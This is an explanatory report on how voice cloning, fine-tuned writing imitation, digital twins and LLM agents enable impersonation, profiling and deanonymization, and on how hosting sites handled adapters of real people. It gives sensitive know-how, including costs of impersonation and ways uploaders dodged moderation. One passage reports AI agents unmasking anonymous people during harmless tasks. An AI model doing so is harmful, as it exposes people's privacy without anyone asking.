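Training people to recognize artificial voices has not yet helped much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not improve their judgments.

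In both cloning studies, the listeners heard strangers' voices. A parent might detect a clone of their daughter more easily because they know her usual phrases, though fear and a bad phone line could make it harder. The clones were also made with a commercial service from 2024 or earlier, so the results may understate how convincing current clones are.

### What hours of recordings still add

Fine-tuning on one speaker improves likeness, at least in a small model. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, trained adapters on 3.5 to 18.5 hours of recordings from each of six speakers. They compared the results with the unchanged model, which received only a short reference clip. Similarity scores rose for all six speakers, by between 1 percent (from 0.450 to 0.455) and 25 percent (from 0.438 to 0.546).

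Sound quality improved less reliably than similarity. An automatic quality score rose for every speaker in one comparison but dropped clearly for two of them in another. The adapters also learned faults in the recordings. For one speaker with a noisy reference clip, fine-tuning lowered the ratio of speech to background noise from 20.4 decibels to 12.4. No human listeners took part, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the gain in similarity. A larger base model might leave less room for improvement.

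None of these studies cloned the same speaker by both methods and compared accent or emotion, but indirect evidence suggests that much of each comes from the base model or the speaker vector. Arık and colleagues gave a British man an American accent by adding the difference between the average American and average British vectors. In *CosyVoice 2* (2024), as few as 400 recordings were enough to fine-tune a reasonably good voice, and most of the fine-tuned voices kept the base model's ability to express emotions that suit the text. MiniMax trains a separate adapter for each emotion, and each adapter works with any speaker, so a clone can sound angry or frightened even if the target's recordings do not.

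The Qwen team fine-tuned two versions of its model on one speaker and tested them on long speech, using texts of up to 2,000 words. The better version had a word error rate below 2 percent in both English and Chinese. But the team compared it with other companies' models, not with its own model working from a clip, so the test does not show how much fine-tuning contributed to the low error rate. The team also measured only whether the words were intelligible. The two versions compress speech in different ways, and the difference in their results suggests that the design of the base model matters a good deal.

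Listener preferences also leave little room for a large gain in naturalness. In May 2025, MiniMax's clones, made from clips alone, led a public ranking in which people chose between speech samples. They scored 1,153 points, give or take 24, against 1,151 for an OpenAI model. The two were effectively tied, since by the usual formula for such rankings, a two-point lead means listeners would prefer the MiniMax voice 50.3 percent of the time. MiniMax notes that some competing systems train each voice on tens of hours of audio. However, the ranking measures how pleasant and natural a voice sounds, not whether it resembles a particular person.

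Training therefore matters most for actors, audiobook narrators, podcasters and politicians, who have hours of clear speech online. Most private people do not have that much, but many have posted a video in which they talk for a few seconds.

### Fraud, and where a rule could act

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues, citing NPR and the Associated Press, report that the man who made the recording received $150 for it and used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million and the telephone company that transmitted the calls $1 million. Barrington and colleagues also cite a 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million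 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

It is harder to say how common such fraud is. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI that mention AI. That figure includes fake videos and written messages as well as cloned voices, and it leaves out victims who never realised the voice was artificial. The listening experiments suggest there may be many such victims.

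A rule against training a model on someone without consent would miss most of this activity, because a fraudster with a three-second clip does not need to train anything. The rule would also treat nearly identical files differently. For what it calls professional voice cloning, MiniMax trains only the speaker vector and uses it in place of the encoder's output. The trained vector has the same form and function as one computed from a clip, but the rule would cover only the trained one.

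A rule for voice services could cover both fine-tuning and cloning from a short clip, because the company receives the recording either way. It could require the speaker to record a statement of consent before the service accepts any audio. Barrington and colleagues also suggest that services add inaudible watermarks to generated speech, but they expect scammers to move to services that don't add them. Scammers can also avoid services by using open models such as Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini. Altering recordings before posting them would help only if the changes disrupted cloning from a clip as well as fine-tuning.

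When a fraudster runs the model on their own laptop, the law can still punish how they use the voice. The fine against the telephone company in the Biden case is a useful precedent, because a cloned voice usually has to pass through a phone network, messaging service or social platform to reach its victim. The companies that run these services are much easier to find than the person who made the fake recording.

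## Imitating a person's writing and inferring facts about them

A written message has no face or voice, so someone imitating a person in writing only has to get the wording and content right. A person's writing also reveals facts about them, so a language model can use it to profile them as well as impersonate them.

### Training on an author's books

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning on one author's passages adjusts the weights θ so that the tokens the author actually chose become more probable. If s is an instruction and y_1, …, y_T are the tokens of a passage, the loss is

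L(θ) = −Σ_{t=1}^{T} ln p_θ(y_t | s, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

A word to which the model assigned a 2 percent probability adds 3.9 to the loss. Raising that probability to 20 percent cuts the addition to 1.6. Full stops and commas are tokens too, so the model learns the length of the author's sentences as well as the words the author favours.

What a model learns from a person's writing depends partly on the instruction paired with each passage. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had a language model describe what happens in each passage and put that description into the instruction. Because the instruction already supplied the events, most of the model's remaining error was in how the author tells them. This kind of training teaches the author's vocabulary and rhythm, but probably fewer of their opinions, because the description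 often supplies those too.

The researchers used hosted fine-tuning to train a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. At $25 per million tokens, the median author's books came to about 3 million tokens. The human writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for the same number of words, though a model's raw output still needs considerable editing to become a book.

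The 28 writers came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. They and the models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a given author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw a passage by the real author. In a separate condition, models without fine-tuning received the same material as the human writers, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

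Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than they are. Each ratio R divides the odds that readers chose the machine's excerpt by the odds that they chose the human's. If p is the share of comparisons that the machine won, then

R = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]², so p = √R / (1 + √R)

The highest ratio among the trained writers, 8.16, therefore means the machine won 74 percent of the comparisons. The table converts all the ratios this way.

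| Judges and question | Machine wins, prompt only | Machine wins, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The two conditions differ in other ways, since the prompted excerpts came from three different models and covered 50 authors, but the change among the trained writers is probably too large to be explained by this. Fine-tuning also removed the clichés and other habits that mark machine prose. A commercial detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, so a publisher or website relying on such software would miss nearly all the fine-tuned text.

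The models imitated authors better than talented strangers did in passages of about a page, which is easier than convincing someone who knows the author. Authors with more published text were no easier to imitate, but even the cheapest model in the study used nearly a million tokens of polished prose, and few private people have published close to that much.

### Private people's messages

With only a few samples of everyday writing, models do much worse. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six language models, without fine-tuning, five texts by each of 400 ordinary authors and a summary of what to write next. Software trained to detect whether two texts share an author then compared each imitation with the real text. It accepted 95 to 97 percent of the imitated news articles and about 96 percent of the emails, but only 50 to 66 percent of the forum posts and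 17 to 21 percent of the blog posts.

The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation. Models given only the summary and no samples still scored 93 to 94 percent, probably because the software also responds to topic. On blogs, the samples roughly doubled the score, from a very low level. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference.

Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because ordinary users have few samples to offer and because a separate model for each user would cost too much. Neither problem applies to someone who is determined to imitate one person and has a long history of that person's messages. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *IMPersona*, with the consent of everyone whose messages they used. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the chat messages of each of twelve people, then had 114 acquaintances, friends and relatives chat for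 three minutes with either the real person or a model.

| Who was chatting | Share of chats in which the partner believed it was the real person |
|---|---|
| Best model working from a prompt | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Model fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The computing cost less than $5. Every model in the table could also look up facts from the person's past messages, but this added little measurable benefit in the test. Without it, the model trained on the full history still passed in 42 percent of chats. The prompted models were larger and more capable, but their only guide to style was one sample conversation of 15 to 38 messages. Part of the gap may come from the amount of text each model was given rather than from training itself.

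Participants who rarely texted with the target were easier to fool, even when they were siblings or friends. Questions about a recent event or the target's current surroundings usually exposed the model. Questions about recent events may work less well now that many models can search the web, but a search will not reveal what the target can see around them.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, separated the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the prompt. They used about 73,000 private messages that one volunteer had accumulated over ten years. One version of the model had a LoRA adapter trained on these messages, another retrieved relevant old messages and added them to each prompt, and a third did both. Seven of the volunteer's acquaintances ranked the models' replies together with the volunteer's real reply.

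The adapter beat the retrieval version in 61 percent of comparisons, and the combined version beat retrieval alone in 69 percent. The adapter helped most with small talk, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences. When asked about films, for example, the adapter alone gave a casual reply naming two genres, while retrieval found a specific favourite, *The Lord of the Rings*, but phrased it less like the volunteer. This fits the loss function, because every message a person sends contains evidence of their style, while a particular opinion may appear in only two or three.

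The acquaintances still chose the real reply most often. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer did not, and they rated some machine replies as more plausible than the real ones. Both panels were tiny, but the same pattern appeared with faces learned from three photographs, which strangers often accepted and acquaintances did not.

More recent work suggests that prompting alone can also imitate a person to some extent. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates the lead author without any fine-tuning. For each reply, it received an autobiography, a personality profile and relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages. In one experiment, people who knew him chose between the system and a friend pretending to be him, and picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When they chose between the system and the man himself, they picked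 him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing.

The game may be too hard to reveal much. In 30 rounds with only human players, people identified their real friend 17 times, which is also no better than guessing. The rules kept players to a set topic and discouraged the personal questions a suspicious friend would ask first. These results therefore do not establish that prompting now works as well as fine-tuning.

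The archive shows that a person's correspondents could make such an imitation. Only 39 percent of its messages were the author's own, and the rest came from nearly 3,000 people he corresponded with. A stranger would struggle to collect a private person's messages, but a former partner or colleague may already have thousands of them.

### Predicting a person's answers

A digital twin is a model set up to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of digital twins based on survey data, treats every twin as an incomplete copy whose behaviour could equally be that of a similar person. For profiling, the main issue is whether a twin reflects the individual or only what is typical of people of the same age, sex and politics.

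In the best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each full transcript into a language model's prompt, with no fine-tuning. The model then predicted each participant's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. It matched participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey.

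That figure is a ratio. The model chose the participant's answer 68.85 percent of the time. Two weeks later, the participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time, and

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The adjustment is reasonable, since no model can predict answers that people change at random. But a model given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14, or about 11 percentage points before the adjustment.

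*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a larger dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Digital twins given these answers in the prompt reached 72 percent accuracy on held-out questions, or 88 percent after normalisation. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes on topics from news sharing to hiring by algorithm. The twins again worked mainly from prompts, but this time all the personal information made almost no difference to their accuracy.

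| | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as accurate | Choosing the same answer | Closeness on the answer scale |
| Random answers | 27% | 62.9% |
| No personal information | – | 73.4% |
| Demographics only | About 58% | 74.6% |
| Full personal information | 69% | 74.8% |

The two accuracy scores use different scales. Peng and colleagues give partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers would score 62.9 percent under this method, so the full twins' 74.8 percent is only 11.9 points better than chance. If random answers count as 0 percent and perfect answers as 100 percent, the full twins score 57 percent in Park and colleagues' test and 32 percent in Peng and colleagues'.

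The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey covers work, religion, family and politics, and Park and colleagues' interviews touched on many of the same themes. In a later revision of their paper, they estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one in ten scored questions and give a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many situations that the earlier answers did not cover. An employer who wants to know whether someone is religious has a task more like Park and colleagues', while predicting how that person would react to a new manager is more like Peng and colleagues'.

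Correlations are a further source of confusion. Park and colleagues calculated them across the questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by knowing that nearly everyone values friendship more than paying taxes. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which tests whether the twin can tell one person from another. The average was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. If both sets of answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation r puts two randomly chosen people in the right order with probability

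1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is 56 percent for the full twins and 55 percent for demographics alone. Accuracy varied by subject. The twins did better on personality and social behaviour and worse on politics, and they were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education.

Newer models have improved on some of this. The revision by Park and colleagues uses Claude Opus 5.5, still through prompts. Given both a participant's interview and their survey answers, the model matched the participant's own answer 73 percent of the time and matched the answer of a model that knew nothing about the participant 64 percent of the time. Given only demographics, the figures were 61 and 75 percent. The richer information thus moved predictions away from a generic answer and toward the individual's. It did not help with games played for real money, where no prompted model predicted people's choices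 better than guessing the average.

Fine-tuning has added surprisingly little here. Peng and colleagues also tried a model fine-tuned on the survey dataset, but they got their best correlation, 0.23, from an ordinary prompted model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on their participants' responses. It reproduced the variety of people's answers better than the prompted model did, but predicted personality about equally well. They trained this one model on the whole group and supplied each person's details in the prompt. It resembles the general face encoders used for images, and a rule about person-specific models would not cover it.

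Two-hour interviews are hard to get, but a profiler might need less material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average, normalised accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Someone who has given a podcast interview or kept a personal blog may have published more than 1,300 words, though rarely in reply to such direct questions about their life.

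### From posts to personal facts and names

People often reveal facts about themselves without stating them. A complaint about a particular junction on the way to work can reveal which city the writer lives in. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could draw such inferences from Reddit comments alone, without fine-tuning. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), human annotators labelled 520 profiles with eight attributes, including age, income, birthplace and relationship status, and GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6 percent of the time.

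Because the labels came from people reading the same comments, the score measures how well GPT-4 matched human readers and leaves out anything those readers could not work out. The larger change was in effort, since the models did the work at about 1/100 of the human readers' cost and in 1/240 of the time. A person could always have spent an afternoon studying one stranger's comments, but few people would have done so for thousands.

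By 2026, AI could also identify people behind anonymous accounts without fine-tuning. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real identity in their profile, and removed the direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access, built on standard models that had not been fine-tuned, correctly named 67 percent of the users. About 90 percent of the names it gave were right, and each profile cost between $1 and $4.

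These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than people who value their anonymity. People who write more are also much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, and tried to match them again. At a threshold where nine in ten matches were correct, they recovered 3.1 percent of users who mentioned just one film in both halves and 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

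Removing names gives limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people and asked models to identify the person behind each one. The best models, two of which had open weights, succeeded in 47 to 48 percent of cases. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 percent of the people even without web search. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still succeeded on 85.3 percent of them. The subjects had all publicised themselves on Reddit and had public web pages, which makes them easier to identify than most private people would be.

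Wen and Li had more success instructing the models to protect privacy, which cut accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. Like output filters, such instructions do nothing against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Identification may not require a malicious request. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes connected anonymous records to real people while carrying out harmless tasks. In a test based on film ratings that Netflix released without names, the agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, compared with 56.0 percent for an older statistical method.

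### How much a limit on fine-tuning would reach

The studies divide fairly cleanly by purpose.

| Work | What the model had to do | How it received the person's material |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Imitate an author's style | Prompt, and a model fine-tuned for each author |
| Wang and colleagues | Imitate everyday writing | Prompt only |
| Shi and colleagues | Chat as a particular person | Prompt, and a model fine-tuned for each person |
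| Guo and colleagues | Reply as a particular person | Prompt, and an adapter for one person |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Chat as a particular person | Prompt only |
| Park and colleagues | Predict answers and choices | Prompt; later also a model fine-tuned on the whole group |
| Toubia and colleagues | Predict survey answers | Prompt only |
| Peng and colleagues | Predict answers in new studies | Mainly prompt; one variant fine-tuned on group data |
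| Staab and colleagues | Infer personal attributes | Prompt only |
| Lermen and colleagues, Wen and Li, Ko and colleagues | Identify anonymous people | Prompt only |

None of the profiling results depends on a person-specific model, so limiting the creation of such models would prevent almost none of this harm. Profiling will probably keep getting easier as general models and web search improve, and neither requires training on the target. Data protection law may address the harm better, because it can apply to the use of someone's personal data whether or not a model is trained on it.

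Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for imitating a person's writing than for imitating their face or voice, at least in the models tested so far. But a limit on fine-tuning would not end written impersonation, even if everyone obeyed it. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the imitation would still have passed in 25 percent of chats, down from 44 percent. That lower figure comes from prompted models that date from 2024.

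Where the training takes place also affects whether a company can block it. Chakrabarty and colleagues sent each author's complete works to a company, which could in principle have recognised famous books and refused the order. A private person's chat messages are much harder to recognise. The model that Shi and colleagues trained on such messages has only 8 billion weights, few enough to train on the consumer graphics cards that hobbyists use for face adapters. A former partner who kept old messages could therefore train an imitation without sending them to any company.

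## How person-specific models are shared and removed

A hosting site can act on a person-specific model only after someone shares it. Most research on sharing covers image models on Civitai, an American website founded in 2022 where users publish adapters and the images they make with them. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

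### Paying someone else to make the model

Civitai users who lack the skill or time to train an adapter can post a bounty, a public request with a reward. They pay in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, 84 percent of which had ended with an award. In 61 percent of them, the requester wanted a LoRA adapter rather than a finished picture, so one reward could pay for a tool that many people would keep using.

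Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, about 7 percent of the total, and 290 of these targeted women. On some of these bounty pages, Civitai displayed a notice that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to request removal.

| | Work-safe requests | Explicit requests |
|---|---|---|
| For a real person | 299 | 24 |
| For a woman | 267 | 23 |
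| With Civitai's notice | 256 (85.6%) | 14 (58.3%) |

The notice was therefore missing more often from explicit requests, where it was most needed. Only ten explicit requests lacked it, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14 explicit requests that carried the notice may be more troubling. They were still online even though Civitai already prohibited explicit depictions of real people and either its software or the requester had marked the pages as involving a real person.

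There were probably more than 24 explicit requests. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests for real people, and it refused to process the most explicit example images. For bounties with such images, they had to rely on the title and description, so they would have missed a target who appeared only in the images.

Most of the targets were actors or other public figures, though 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence. In four cases the requester claimed that the target was themselves or their spouse. One of them made the claim only after other users had questioned the request, and Civitai gave the supposed spouse no way to confirm it.

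### Uploads, downloads and what the labels leave out

Bounties were a small part of the traffic. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models, mostly LoRA adapters, that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. The first appeared in November 2022, the month they say the site launched, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when FLUX.1 was released.

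The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them. Half of the accounts had shared only one model each, while the rest averaged more than 23 and supplied 96 percent of the total. A site could therefore cut the supply considerably by banning the about 1,400 repeat uploaders, at least until they opened new accounts.

Hawkins and colleagues also reviewed by hand 15,349 popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger repository for AI models of all kinds. They counted 2,083 that targeted identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. (Their separate totals for the two families of base model add up to 2,081.) Such models made up 18 percent of those examined on Civitai and 4 percent on Hugging Face.

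All these figures come from metadata, meaning the names, tags, descriptions and download counts attached to each file. Metadata is good evidence of whom an uploader meant to depict and how much interest the model attracted. It is much weaker evidence of how much the model was used, because one person may download the same file several times or make thousands of pictures from a single download.

Tags are also a poor guide to sexual purpose. Only 0.2 percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", while 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy", but Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the tag "nude". Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face, though this does not prove that the subjects refused consent.

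Models of private people are the hardest to count. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and some depicted people few would call celebrities. The hand-labelled sample left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, which probably include most models of someone's classmate or former partner.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar total using a different label. In January 2025, 33,804 of Civitai's 221,304 adapters, or 15 percent, had a "person of interest" flag, which marks models that imitate a real individual. After removing fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, they were left with the names of 16,078 people. Many uploaders had disguised the names to avoid moderation. The close agreement between the two studies makes the scale credible, but both would miss models with no label.

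### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Until spring 2025, Civitai's rules were stricter about the images on its pages than about the models that produced them. An uploader could offer an adapter of an actress without breaking the wording of the rules, as long as the sample images were decent. Civitai could not see what people generated after downloading it. The site could moderate more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of children, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of them.

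404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, under pressure from card payment processors, Civitai stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. The site still lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer buy Buzz by card or start new memberships.

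A day before the suspension, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and cites new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban applied to both celebrities and private individuals, even if the picture was innocuous. It included fan art of a film character if the character had the actor's face. Civitai added that it was working on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some models to return.

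The episode suggests that payment companies can get a hosting site to change its policy faster than complaints from the people depicted can. Civitai had hosted these models for two and a half years, with a removal procedure that left each person to find the model and object to it. Pressure from payment processors ended that policy within weeks. However, the new rule excluded even a consenting adult's model of herself, and this kind of pressure works only on sites that need card payments.

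Wagner and Cetinic later gave the news site 404 Media a list of the deleted models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* puts the number at 50,000 or more, well above the 33,804 flagged adapters in January. Four more months of uploads at December's rate would bring the total to about 43,000. The rest may be models without a flag, or uploads may have risen further.

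### Re-uploads and file hashes

Users had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that payment companies wanted changes, and they worked faster after the announcement. Hundreds of people joined a chat group to help save the models. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A search for a celebrity's name would not have found them, and a moderator could not have told from the page whom a model depicted.

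A neutral name doesn't hide a file from software that examines its contents. Civitai identifies each model by its SHA-256 hash, a string of 256 bits that a standard formula computes from the file. If H is the formula and f and g are two files, then

f = g ⇒ H(f) = H(g)

f ≠ g ⇒ H(f) ≠ H(g), except with negligible probability

A file's hash depends only on its contents, so a renamed copy of a model has the same hash as the original. A hosting site could keep a list of the hashes of removed models and compare every upload with it. For 50,000 models, the list would take up 1.6 megabytes. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the chance that an unrelated file would match one on the list by accident is about 4 in 10⁷³. The site wouldn't need to run the model or know whose face it produces.

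However, the hash shows only whether two files are identical. A copy that differs by a single bit has a different hash, even if it generates the same face, and so does a new adapter trained on the same photographs. A hash list is therefore well suited to stopping people who copy thousands of known files, as the archivists were doing. But it can't detect the first model of a private person, because nobody has removed that model before.

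A perceptual hash can still match a picture after someone resizes or slightly edits it. An adapter contains weights and no picture, so for a comparable check, a site would have to generate test images from each upload and run face recognition on them. That would take computing time for every file, and the site would need a reference photograph of each person it meant to protect. Photographs of celebrities are easy to obtain, but protecting everyone else would require a database of private people's faces, which many of them would reasonably refuse to join.

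### The hosting sites in 2026

Ghosh and colleagues reported in early 2026 that both work-safe and explicit depictions of real people still appeared to be on Civitai despite its ban. They did not count the depictions, so it is unclear whether these were a few leftovers or a steady flow of new uploads.

404 Media (2025) reports that many of Civitai's model makers had moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art. By July 2025, Tensor.Art was under the same pressure from payment companies, and it restricted models of real celebrities too. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, also from 404 Media, reports that Tensor.Art described the restriction as temporary.

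Hugging Face's position is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy that prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, and Wagner and Cetinic also understood it to exclude models of real people who have not agreed. 404 Media, quoting somewhat different wording, found no explicit ban on such models, only on sexual content made without consent. The company may have changed the text in between. Sexual models of celebrities break the rules on either reading, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of them with explicit file names. These can be found by searching file names, without a hash list or face recognition.

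Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that users publish and visitors run in a browser. For the most recent audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested Spaces that edit photographs. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the nine most popular undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3 percent of the audited Spaces had any moderation. Of the visitor requests the researchers recorded, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

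Bouchaud and Semenzin relied partly on a language model to classify what they found, so the exact percentages could shift. The tools also work from one photograph and need no person-specific adapter, but they are further evidence that Hugging Face checks little before users' work becomes public. In a letter of 30 July 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company what review a hosted tool had to pass before publication (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two national authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

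### Did removal reduce access or move it?

Some people certainly lost access to these models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained in a Telegram channel that the removals "really affect me". Before the ban, anyone could type a name into a popular website and download a model with sample pictures attached. The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the deleted models, and a casual visitor could not search for them by name.

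A tenth is a minimum, because the archivists were still uploading when 404 Media counted and could have uploaded files to sites other than Hugging Face. They may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the copies would meet more than a tenth of the demand. But demand was fairly widely spread. The hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models accounted for just under 10 percent of all downloads, so saving only a few popular models would have left most users without the one they wanted.

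Sharing of adapters and related material rose briefly on 4chan, a less public, anonymous message board, in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) treats this as a possible sign that users had moved from Civitai. The timing fits, but a short rise on one board could have other causes, and it is unclear whether the rise came close to matching the traffic Civitai had lost.

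*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models remain available after deletion. It examines a 4chan board for sexual image requests over 41 days in early 2026. The researchers collected links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, almost all on one archive, which they do not name. Nearly all the archived models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63 percent of them at least once, but they could still be downloaded.

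The 63 percent figure shows that deletion often fails for models people still want, but it does not measure how often deletion succeeds. Cui and colleagues collected only working links, so their data exclude any model that deletion had removed completely. They conclude that sites should concentrate on preventing publication. The case for this is strong, because a file that a site rejects at upload has not yet reached any of its users, while users had already downloaded the "Celebrity" models on Civitai millions of times by the time of the ban.

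Even a perfect check at upload would mostly protect famous women. Of the sexual models on the 4chan board, 864 were adapters of specific people, and 98.6 percent of these were of female celebrities. But among the pictures and videos that users posted, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual fakes and classified 56 percent as showing people who were not celebrities. The true share may be lower, since their software agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time and could mistake a little-known influencer for a private person. Such errors are still far too small to explain the difference between the adapters and the posted fakes.

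The difference probably comes from how people make the images. Celebrities attract enough interest that someone will train an adapter and others will share it. Users on the board who wanted images of a classmate or colleague usually posted a photograph and asked a more skilled member to make them, often with a tool that needs only that one picture. If an adapter would help, the skilled member could train one in an evening and never upload it. Hosting sites can do little in either case. The images seldom left the thread where someone had requested them, so many of the people depicted may never learn that the images exist.

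## What companies that sell fine-tuning can check

Unlike a hosting site, a company that sells hosted fine-tuning can refuse a job before a person-specific model exists. It can verify the customer's identity, screen the training data, ask for proof that the targeted person agreed, test the finished model, monitor its use and close the customer's account.

### Which companies still sell it

Fine-tuning of text models is becoming harder to buy. OpenAI is closing its self-service programme in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring. On 7 May 2026, it closed the programme to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can order new training until 6 January 2027, and their existing models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.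 Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, also marks fine-tuning as deprecated in its documentation.

Other large companies have kept offering fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Chakrabarty and colleagues trained this model on living authors' books. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

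Replicate, which runs other developers' models for paying customers, offers to train adapters for FLUX image models on a chosen subject. Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, is more restrictive. Its *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) let customers fine-tune the models on its servers only "if permitted". Black Forest Labs closed its public fine-tuning service in late 2025, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of flux-finetune*, but CometAPI, a reseller, still lists its own fine-tuning product.

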